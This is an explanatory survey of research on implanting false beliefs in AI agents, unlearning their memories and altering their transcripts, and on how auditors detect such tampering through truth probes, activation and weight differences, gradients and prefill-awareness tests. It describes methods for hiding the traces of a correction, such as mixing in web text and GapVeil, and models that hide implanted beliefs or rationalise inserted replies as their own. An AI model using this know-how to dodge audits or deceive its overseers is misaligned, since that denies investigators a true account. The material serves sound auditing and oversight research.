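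Reasoning for longer did not help either. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They used four methods to extend its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions and question the reliability of its knowledge. It still gave false answers about as often as before. In at most 10% of cases, its reasoning began with one version of the fact and ended with the other. On the cake question, it noted that 350°F was common advice but chose 450°F.

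Blatant falsehoods were much more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanted beliefs may still depend on context or involve playing a role. *Believe It or Not* tested the second possibility by telling an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. The pretending model answered ordinary questions in much the same way as the trained model. But when a false answer would have caused harm, it gave up the subtle falsehoods and the false events from before its cutoff far more often than the trained model did, so pretence is an unlikely explanation for the trained model's answers about those facts.

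The most effective challenge was to put evidence in the model's context. When the researchers inserted a web search result that described the true version in detail, the models' support for the false fact fell substantially. An agent trained on the disk story might therefore change its account if it found the database log with its own delete command. That change wouldn't have to come from a recovered memory, because the unedited model moved towards the false version about as readily when the researchers gave it a false search result. It would show that the agent accepts convincing documents, so a forged log could also change its answer.

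### Warning a model about the method

Teaching a model about synthetic document fine-tuning did not help it resist the method. The researchers first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's earlier description of the method, then on a false account, which it adopted as fully as it had without the first step. Putting the description in an already trained model's context did not help it either.

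The researchers also tried labelling every training document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. The labels weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked to rate the documents, the original Llama model identified many as looking machine-written, but this evidently did not lead it to reject their content during training.

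Only one kind of warning, an instruction to pretend that a false account was true, kept the model from adopting the false facts across all the classes. The researchers put this instruction at the start of each training conversation and removed it before testing, when the model gave true answers again. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

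In tests on open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger models adopted the false facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, adopted them very strongly after training on invented conversations. All of these models are much less capable than the ones companies now use as agents, and the researchers say future training might teach models to question their own beliefs.

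### What truth probes pick up

The third part of belief depth concerns the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from them. A truth probe estimates the probability that the model represents a statement as true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·a is their dot product, and b is a constant. Training the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, a statement with activations (1, 0.5) has w·a = 1.5, which gives p = 82%. A statement with activations (0.2, 1) has w·a = −0.6, which gives p = 35%.

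The researchers trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about which categories companies, people, plants and other things belonged to, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe labelled the false version true and the real version false for most of these facts, except the blatantly false ones. It did the same for many facts that the researchers had only put in a prompt. Prompted models abandoned their false claims easily, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model holds a claim deeply.

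A second, adversarial probe was more demanding. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects with no extra training. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood in 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. If the probe could recognise a falsehood in a subject it had never seen, the implanted falsehoods must have had something in common. The researchers included the implanted true facts to stop the probe from simply flagging anything the model had learned recently.

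This probe found most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every false event from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it. When the researchers removed the implanted true facts, the probe could also use signs of recent synthetic training. It then caught more of the pre-cutoff events, but still none of the later ones.

Successful detection doesn't mean the model disbelieved the claim. The researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable features and found that resemblance to hypothetical scenarios lowered a statement's score, while "normalness" raised it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. The probe may partly have been detecting this style, which developers could avoid.

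An investigator would also struggle to build such a probe for the deleted table. To detect each false fact, the researchers trained a probe on 19 other known falsehoods from the same training run, but someone looking for a single false account would have no such examples. To reduce computation, the researchers also trained this model without ordinary web text, which may have made its traces unusually strong.

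### Where a false incident report would fit

None of the 24 facts concerned the model's own conduct, so comparing the disk story with them takes some inference. The story seems much closer to the false events than to the false law of gravity, because disks do fail and the claim concerns one night on one server, without affecting the rest of the model's knowledge. If the agent's weights hold nothing about the deletion, the story resembles an event from after the cutoff. If the developers had already trained the agent on transcripts of the job, the story would be more like an event from before the cutoff, since the agent would have learned a conflicting version. In both cases, these experiments suggest that the story could hold up well under questioning and that a probe might well fail to identify it as false.

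Developers could estimate in advance how strongly a trained model would believe a false fact. For all 24 facts, the researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. A simple curve based on this probability explained around 60% of the variation between facts in most later tests of belief.

However, the post-cutoff events were easy cases because the unedited model already tended to favour the false versions. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, and the false versions said that these had not happened. An unedited model might also favour a plain disk failure over a mistaken deletion, but the fuller account needs the disk to hold only one table and the monitor to be offline at the same moment. Each coincidence that removes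 a contradiction also makes the account less plausible and therefore harder to implant.

### Reading the topic from unrelated text

Even if the model's answers are consistent, the training may be obvious to someone with a copy of the original model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences across samples for each of the first five tokens.

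Much of the difference depends on the particular text, and averaging over many texts tends to cancel that part out. For example, if three texts give the differences (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1), the average is (3, 0). If training has pushed the model towards one subject whatever the text, that push remains in the average, as the 3 does here.

The researchers used two methods, Patchscope and steering, to turn the average difference into words. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that leads the model to output the tokens most closely associated with it. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers steered a small model trained on the false cake facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake-baking method.

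They tested 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 they had trained on synthetic documents about false facts. The others had learned to give bad advice, to love cats, or to hide a secret word in a guessing game. An agent running on GPT-5 received the Patchscope words and the steered text, and had to work out what the training had been for. Another model graded its description from 1 to 5. For false facts, a 2 meant identifying the subject, and higher grades required specific claims. The table gives the percentage of models for which the agent's average grade reached each level.

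| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91 | 30 |
| Conversation only, with 50 questions to both models | 39 | 1 |

For the deleted table, a grade of 2 would mean working out that somebody had trained the agent on server hardware incidents, which might be enough to make an investigator look further. An answer with a higher grade might reveal the false cause, but the agent given activation differences produced such answers much less often.

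The auditor may not need the version from just before the false training. For five false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues replaced the original chat model in the comparison with the version from before any chat training. The difference then also included all of the chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. A company that built its AI on a published model might therefore give an auditor a usable comparison without meaning to. In these tests, though, the false facts were the last thing the model had learned.

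### How ordinary text covers the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected that the constant push was a form of overfitting. Every training document concerned the same subject, so a model could predict them better by leaning towards that subject all the time. To check this, they removed the push by replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's:

h′ = P h_old + (I − P) h_new

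Here P projects onto the direction of the average difference, and I is the identity matrix. If that direction is (1, 0), the original activations are (4, 2) and the new ones are (7, 5), the result is (4, 5). The first number comes from the original model and the second from the trained model, so the other changes from training remain. This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the synthetic documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected under the overfitting explanation.

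If the trace arises because all the documents share a subject, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of web text. Even 4,000 pages weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Adding web text also made the false facts less effective in Llama 3.2 1B, but the reduction was much smaller in the other two models.

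*Believe It or Not* trains models on equal amounts of synthetic text and ordinary web text. It adds the web text to stop models from mentioning the false fact at odd moments, but the web text also hides the fact from this method.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a way to recover some of what the mixing hides. They compare logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

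Δ(v) = score of token v in the new model − score of token v in the original model

Suppose the text is "The train left at". The original agent gives "noon" a score of 5 and "disk" a score of 1, while the retrained agent gives them 5 and 2.5. Neither agent is at all likely to write "disk" here, so readers of their answers wouldn't see a difference. But Δ for "disk" is 1.5, and if "disk" gains in thousands of unrelated sentences, the pattern becomes easy to see. The method usually takes 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens that gained most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists.

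On small Qwen models trained on the false cake facts, this method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every data mixture tested, including one with two pages of web text for each synthetic document. It also improved the scores of an agent that had to identify what the models had been trained on. The comparison covers only one set of blatantly false claims in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

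A test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was closer to a real audit. Other researchers had trained this model on 52 false claims about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, and had then trained it to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, one claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" was on 12.5% of the lists.

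The researchers had the list of claims when they interpreted these tokens. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to find out what the model had learned about it. False leads can also appear, because mixing in more web text often raised the scores of vulgar and sexual words. The results also depend on the test text. When the researchers used multilingual text, colour words appeared that pointed to a false claim about answers in Spanish. Someone investigating the deleted table could use text about databases and hardware, although words such as "disk" and "failure" would also score higher after honest training on maintenance reports.

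Other follow-ups try to express the difference in sentences instead of lists of words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool and tests it on prompts that never mention the hidden subject or trigger the trained behaviour, so any clue has to come from the activations.

### Reading the difference between the weights

An auditor can also compare the model's weights before and after training. Even after training on thousands of documents, the strongest components of the difference can show what the training was about, although the difference doesn't identify a single key as it does for a ROME edit.

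In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract each original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and apply singular value decomposition to the difference. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, their software records how closely its activations align with each direction. If any token in a later input falls outside the range seen so far, the software flags the input and then widens the range to include that token's value.

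The method was tested on models with backdoors, which drop their safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of prompts with a trigger and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It also flagged 36% to 95% of questions about topics that other developers had tried to remove from three models by unlearning.

The false alarm rate falls as the software processes more harmless inputs. After n inputs from the same source, the chance that the latest one has the highest value so far in a given direction is 1/n, and the chance that it has the lowest is also 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

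2t / n

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so this limit on the false alarm rate falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may fall outside the range in many directions at once but count as only one false alarm.

Zhong and Raghunathan did not test implanted false facts. If the method also works for those, an auditor could ask the retrained agent about several lost tables and check whether only the question about this one triggered an alarm. That result would show that the agent had been specially trained on the subject, but not whether the training was false. The difference between the weights would also contain everything else the developers had changed in the same update, and the auditor would have to sort through it. In several commercial chat models, the strongest directions in that difference corresponded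 to mathematics, emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

The method mostly depends on having the original model. When the researchers applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected every trigger in some models and did little better than guessing in others.

It is hard to tell whether an auditor should start with weights or activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers had never compared the two approaches directly. *Watch the Weights* reports how many individual inputs its software flags at a given false alarm rate, while the activation studies grade an agent's description of the whole training run, so their scores aren't comparable.

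### What the retrained model can tell an auditor

The retrained agent no longer has its original activations, so it can't subtract them to find what changed. If training has shifted an activation from (4, 2) to (7, 2), the agent computes with (7, 2), and nothing in those numbers shows that the first one used to be 4. Its answers about the disk can all be consistent even though an auditor with both models sees the same shift in every text. The shift comes from the concentrated training, and would probably be there even if the account were true.

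Models can sometimes name the subject of their training when asked. *Believe It or Not* tested this by telling models that they had recently been trained on false information and asking what it might be. Without the tag and the web text, some models named the right subject, but they named it about as often when told that the information was true. They showed no sign of knowing that it was false. With both precautions in place, they almost never named the subject in a single answer. A second model that questioned them over four turns, without knowing the subject, could still help identify it.

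The researchers also asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and the models often stated the implanted fact. An auditor can ask this without the original model, a probe or access to the weights. The researchers attribute the question's success to the synthetic documents, which repeatedly described the false facts as unexpected, and they recommend leaving such wording out. Maintenance reports rarely describe a disk failure as surprising, so the question would probably be less useful for finding the false account of the deleted table.

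## What unlearning leaves behind

Developers can also use unlearning to remove knowledge of the deletion from the agent's weights without replacing it with a false account. They would only need to do this if the company had trained the agent on transcripts of the job. An investigator might want to know whether the developers used unlearning, whether they targeted the deleted table, and what the removed transcripts contained. Each question needs different evidence, and a test that answers one may not help with the others.

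### Two ways to make a model forget

Unlearning starts by dividing text into a forget set, whose effect on the model should disappear, and a retain set, whose effect should stay. For the deleted table, the forget set would be the transcripts of the job that went wrong, and the retain set would be the transcripts of other jobs. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the usual training objective as

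L = L_forget(D_f) + λ L_retain(D_r)

Here D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The forget loss falls as the model stops responding to the forget set as it did before. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Many methods lower the probability of the unwanted text. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, because each tenfold cut in a text's probability improves the forget loss by the same amount. Training therefore keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped producing the text. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that its gradient ascent model ended up answering questions, including those about the retain set, by repeating the word "always".

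Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. If r is the text's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the original, the NPO loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when r = 1. It falls to 0.19 when r = 0.1 and to 0.02 when r = 0.01. The first tenfold cut therefore gains the model 1.20, but the second gains only 0.17.

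Other methods scramble the model's internal representation of the text. The best known, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), picks a random direction v and a scale c, then trains the model to bring one layer's activations on the forget set close to c·v. Its forget loss is the squared distance ‖M(x) − c·v‖², where M(x) is the layer's activations on text x. After training, later layers get much the same meaningless vector whether the text concerns a date filter or a failed disk.

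### What retraining would have produced

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither approach deserves the name unlearning unless the result is close to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, so they compare the range of models each procedure could produce:

distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is zero for exact unlearning, which developers can rarely achieve for large models. Yoon and colleagues don't specify which distance measure to use, but the distance must always be measured from the retrained model.

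Many tests instead check only whether the model fails to give the old answer, so an agent that refuses every question about the table would get a perfect score. A retrained agent, which has never read about the job, wouldn't refuse. It would guess that a mistaken command or failed hardware was responsible, because it knows that tables usually disappear for those reasons. Refusals and gibberish are therefore signs that somebody intervened.

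The difference can also be internal. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes models that passed the usual output tests, but their activations differed from a retrained model's much more than two retrained models' activations differ from each other.

Even full retraining may not protect the removed text from someone with access to both versions of the model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts the removed data using the model's outputs from before and after retraining.

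### Telling an unlearned model from the original

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that a classifier could recognise an unlearned model from its answers to questions unrelated to the forget set, with accuracies above 90%.

The experiments applied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, to four models with between 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The forget set came from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The unrelated prompts came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. One type of classifier used the text of each answer, which another model had turned into a vector. A second type used the activations from just before the model computes its scores for the next token. Both were small two-layer neural networks.

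The results depend heavily on the unlearning method. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, NPO could be detected from text alone with 99% to 100% accuracy on the smallest model, Zephyr-7B, for every type of prompt. NPO had damaged the model's general ability, so its answers were worse on all subjects. RMU is much harder to detect from text. On MMLU questions, the text classifier was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B, which is close to guessing, and 96% for the largest model, Yi-34B. Detecting RMU from activations was much more reliable, with accuracy generally above 90% on unrelated prompts.

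The next table gives the text classifier's accuracy for RMU, as a percentage, by the prompts used to train and test it.

| Model | Training prompts | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP only | 95.5 | 51.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP and MMLU | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Yi-34B | WMDP and MMLU | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

A classifier trained only on WMDP learns to recognise the broken answers that RMU produces there, which don't appear elsewhere. It needs examples of ordinary answers from unlearned models to detect the fainter differences.

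These accuracies are for single answers, but an auditor can ask more than one question. Suppose the classifier is right 67.6% of the time for both original and unlearned models, and its mistakes on different prompts are independent. A majority vote over 101 answers would then be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a classifier that mislabels a model because of its normal style will probably mislabel it on most prompts.

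### The internal fingerprint

To find what the classifiers were detecting, Chen and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the activations and measured how far each answer's activations lay along the strongest direction. For NPO, the distributions from the original and unlearned models differed visibly in the final layer. For RMU, the final layer showed no such difference, but earlier feed-forward blocks did, including those whose weights RMU had changed.

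In one of Paper Notes' examples, the original Yi-34B and a version unlearned with RMU both answer a question about clustering algorithms correctly and give sensible explanations. But across 3,000 MMLU questions, the RMU version's activations are clearly shifted in layers 13 to 15. By the final layer, the shift no longer follows a single direction, but a small neural network can still learn to recognise it.

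Chen and colleagues also conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. But the four models come from four different families, so something other than size could explain the difference between Zephyr and Yi.

An auditor could create training examples for such a classifier by applying unlearning to a similar public model, much as they could make practice edits to help detect rewritten facts. According to Paper Notes, classifiers trained on three of the four models worked reasonably well on the others, but those trained on Llama did not. The classifier also only distinguishes original models from unlearned ones, so even if it does this accurately, it might still label an agent as unlearned when its developers had fine-tuned it for some innocent reason.

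These experiments also try to make a model forget whole fields of knowledge. Making it forget one night's work on one server should need a smaller change, which may leave a weaker trace.

### Finding the removed item

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Deepak, Mou and colleagues tested the removal of a single item. They assume the auditor knows that unlearning took place and wants to find out what it removed. In their test, FUMA, the auditor gets an unlearned model and a list of questions, one of which was the unlearning target.

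They produced 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B. For most versions, they removed the answer to one question about an invented author or a real celebrity, using gradient ascent on that question and ordinary training on a retain set. They made the changes in LoRA's small add-on matrices. The table shows how often each method picked the right question out of five. In the hard version, all five concern the same person.

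| Method | Mixed questions (%) | Same person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 reads the answers | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Loss, best version | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Gradient size | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Gradient size in LoRA matrices relative to other weights | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Judging from the answers, GPT-4 did barely better than guessing. Using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, worked no better than that, but the gradient of the loss was far more informative. Deepak and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss on the target but not on its neighbours, which creates a narrow bump with steep sides. The loss at the top of the bump can still be lower than the loss on some harder question, so its height isn't much use. The gradient is more useful because it measures the steepness of the sides.

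The best method still found the target 98% of the time among 1,000 candidates. The researchers also tested it on 30 models with all 2,878 questions in the celebrity dataset as candidates. It first picked the three most likely celebrities, then ranked the questions about them. The right question came first for 90% of the models.

The 99% figure requires access to the separate LoRA matrices. If developers merge these matrices into the main weights before handing the model over, the auditor can't compute the ratio. Using only the gradients on the other weights identified the target 32.7% of the time. An auditor with a copy of the original model could also compare the loss before and after unlearning, which identified the target 49.3% of the time. Deepak and colleagues found that the size of the LoRA matrices made no difference and take this as a sign that the method would work on full fine-tuning,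 but they did not test that.

It is also unclear how much these models had forgotten. The researchers chose 600 passes over the target as the point where answers began to change. In one of their examples, the model still said after 600 passes that an author was born in Brussels, and switched to Montreal only after 700. Longer unlearning made the target stand out more in the gradients, so thorough removal would probably not have helped the developers hide it.

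For the deleted table, the auditor would ask about many lost tables and check whether the gradients pointed to one of them. A clear result would be good evidence that developers had targeted that table, but it wouldn't reveal what they had removed. The auditor would also need separate evidence that any unlearning had happened, because one table would rank first even if none had been unlearned.

### How a gap gives itself away

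Suppose the agent will discuss every table it has worked on except one. Anyone who notices the refusal learns which table matters. Deepak and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that unusual refusals can reveal which subjects and questions developers removed, even to an outsider who sees only text answers.

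Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, distinguish what such an outsider can see from what the model's provider can show. The provider has the original model as well as the unlearned one, and can measure the gap between them for any answer:

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If unlearning cuts a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005, that token adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the total before averaging, while a token with an unchanged probability adds nothing.

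They calculated how well G separated removed data from retained data after eleven unlearning methods. When they removed a tenth of a dataset about invented authors from Llama 3 8B, G had an AUROC of about 97% or more for nine of the methods. It was only 62% for gradient ascent and 80% for a method called CEU. The AUROC can also vary widely with the data. For RMU, it was 99.9% on the invented authors but 52.9% on a collection of books, where even a provider with both models could hardly tell what it had removed.

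Tiwary and colleagues also simulated an outsider who sees only the answers and looks for abnormal ones. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this outsider's AUROC ranged from 60% to 87%, depending on the unlearning method.

They aim to let a provider prove to a user that it has honoured a deletion request without telling everybody else. They first train the model further to widen the gap wherever it is too small, then hide the gap with a procedure called GapVeil. The original model drafts each answer, and the software computes G. If G is above a threshold, the software rejects the draft and asks for another one without the words in the rejected draft. With GapVeil, the outsider's AUROC was between 61% and 65% for all eleven methods.

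The same procedure would suit a company that wanted to hide a correction. But the procedure keeps the original model running, with all its information about the table, and uses the unlearned model only to decide which drafts to block. An investigator with access to the company's servers would find both models.

### Bringing the content back

Unlearning often suppresses content that further training can restore, much as a prompt can recover the old answer after some direct edits. Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether unlearning reduces performance on the retain set and whether brief retraining, or "relearning", restores what was lost. Ideally, the loss would be permanent and limited to the forget set.

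In the main experiments, researchers removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, through a series of 100 requests. They then fine-tuned the model on the removed text. The original model was 78.9% accurate on the forget set and 65.5% accurate on the retain set.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned (%) | Forget set, relearned (%) | Retain set, unlearned (%) | Retain set, relearned (%) |
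|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

Both gradient ascent models look ruined after unlearning, but with relearning one recovers completely and the other hardly at all. Even before relearning, their activations differ. The activations of the model that recovers have moved only a short distance from the original's, while the other model's have moved roughly ten times as far. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal processing intact.

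These recoveries are weak evidence that the content was still there, because the researchers trained the models on the same text they had removed. Some scores ended up higher than the original model's. The researchers suggest that unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but extra training on the same text seems a simpler explanation. The method would be even less useful to an investigator. If they had the transcripts of the job, they wouldn't need the agent to recover them, and an agent trained on them would only be reproducing its new training text.

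Training on unrelated text is a fairer test because the text can't teach the model what it was meant to forget. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems and then testing them on the biology questions in WMDP. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 73.2%. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. The other results were less clear. One version improved just as much on MMLU, so it had probably recovered its general ability, and another went up by only 5 points.

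The author also read some of the answers, mostly after a different intervention, which removed the main direction in which the unlearned model's activations differed from the original's. When an answer had switched to the correct option, the model's reasoning supported it only 40% to 47% of the time. In the other cases, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or was unrelated to it. The samples were small, but they suggest that multiple-choice scores overstate how much knowledge comes back. An investigator would need the agent to recount a series of events, which is harder than picking one of four options.

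Recovering unlearned information doesn't always prove that a model retained it, either. According to OpenTrain AI's summary of *Suppression or Deletion*, restoration was high even in models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because they kept general features from their earlier training. Similarly, after a little training on database work, an agent that never saw the transcripts might produce a believable story about a misread date filter, since that is a common way to lose a table.

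Xu and colleagues found one method whose effects seemed both targeted and permanent. It changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. In one run, it cut accuracy to 27.8% on the forget set and 51.4% on the retain set, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. But they had weakened the relearning for this test by leaving out the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance.

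An investigator can sometimes recover unlearned facts without training the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned facts in English. It passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi in its own script. Related facts still in the weights can also reveal the missing one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that tests overestimate forgetting if they ignore related facts that the model holds with low confidence. If the retain set includes the repair to the filter code and the apology to the customer, the agent could use them to work out much of what happened.

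### What the model says about the gap

After unlearning removed Brussels, the model in FUMA output "Montreal", with no sign that anything was missing. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, warns that unlearning can produce made-up answers like this, or refusals that hide knowledge the model still has. It proposes "honest ignorance" as the goal instead.

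*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tested whether unlearned models recognise what they don't know. Models unlearned with RMU and similar methods rarely did. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" about the forget set, but the researchers found that this did not reflect real self-knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the models' apparent honesty depended largely on where the "I don't know" option appeared.

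Even a sincere "I don't know" would not mean that the agent had noticed the correction. It would give the same answer whether it had never learned about the table or its developers had removed everything it knew about it. To tell which had happened, the agent would need evidence that it used to know more, such as a support ticket in which the customer thanks it for explaining what went wrong.

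## Whether models notice altered conversations and reasoning

Developers can also edit the transcript of the job without changing the agent's weights. The edited version is then the agent's only record of what it wrote, so it has to judge from the text whether the words in it are its own.

### How a model recognises its own messages

Chat software labels every message in the context with a role, such as "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this label matters by placing the same neutral text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message (which normally carries the developer's instructions). Only the label and its formatting differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were clearly distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those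 13 could also use the distinction when asked who wrote the message. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% for text labelled as its own, and at most 7% for the same text under the other labels.

The models had not written any of this text, so a label alone can make a model claim somebody else's words as its own. The effect can also depend on small details. When the researchers left out an empty reasoning block that Qwen3.8-27B's software normally adds to its earlier replies, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%.

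An altered assistant turn keeps its assistant label, which suggests that the model wrote it. Only the turn's style, content or fit with the rest of the conversation can suggest otherwise. Style can be a strong cue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models' internal representations of who is speaking depend more on how a text sounds than on its role label.

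### A test with everyday preferences

Wang and colleagues measured prefill awareness with questions such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They chose trivial subjects because a model might reject a harmful or political statement without suspecting anybody had inserted it. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then knew which option the model would normally choose and could insert text favouring the other.

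The researchers tested eight models with three kinds of inserted text: reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, which the model had to continue; the first 25 words or so of an answer; and a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. In the main tests, the model had written the inserted text itself on instruction, so there was no other author to recognise. After each continuation, the researchers asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

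The table shows the percentage of cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 flagged text that went against its preferences. The last two columns show cases in which it detected the text or resisted it, but not both.

| Altered text | Flagged | Flagged, but kept to the inserted choice | Returned to its own choice without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Start of an answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
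| Complete earlier reply | 9 | 4 | 28 |

When the researchers altered the start of an answer, the model usually kept arguing for the inserted option, even if it later said the text wasn't its own. When they altered an earlier reply, it was much more likely to change its answer without flagging anything. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting an alteration and resisting it was only 0.08.

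A model's resistance to an inserted reply can look like an ordinary change of mind. After an inserted reply in favour of open-plan offices, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and explained the earlier choice as if it had made it: "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more than Opus, including 89% of the altered reasoning and 66% of the altered openings. It also wrongly flagged up to 4% of unaltered text, depending on the kind of text. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 8% of its own reasoning. Four other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever flagged anything.

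### What gives an insertion away

Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions without changing the arguments, to separate the effect of style from that of content. They also compared insertions that opposed the model's preference with insertions that supported it. The table gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model flags 10% of insertions, an odds ratio of 4.7 raises this to 34%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it at 10%.

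| Model | Detection: reworded by another model | Detection: opposes preference | Resistance: reworded by another model | Resistance: opposes preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, a foreign style made detection much more likely but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the model disagreed with the text. Style made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate. The table omits the four models with almost no detections, but disagreement strongly increased their resistance too.

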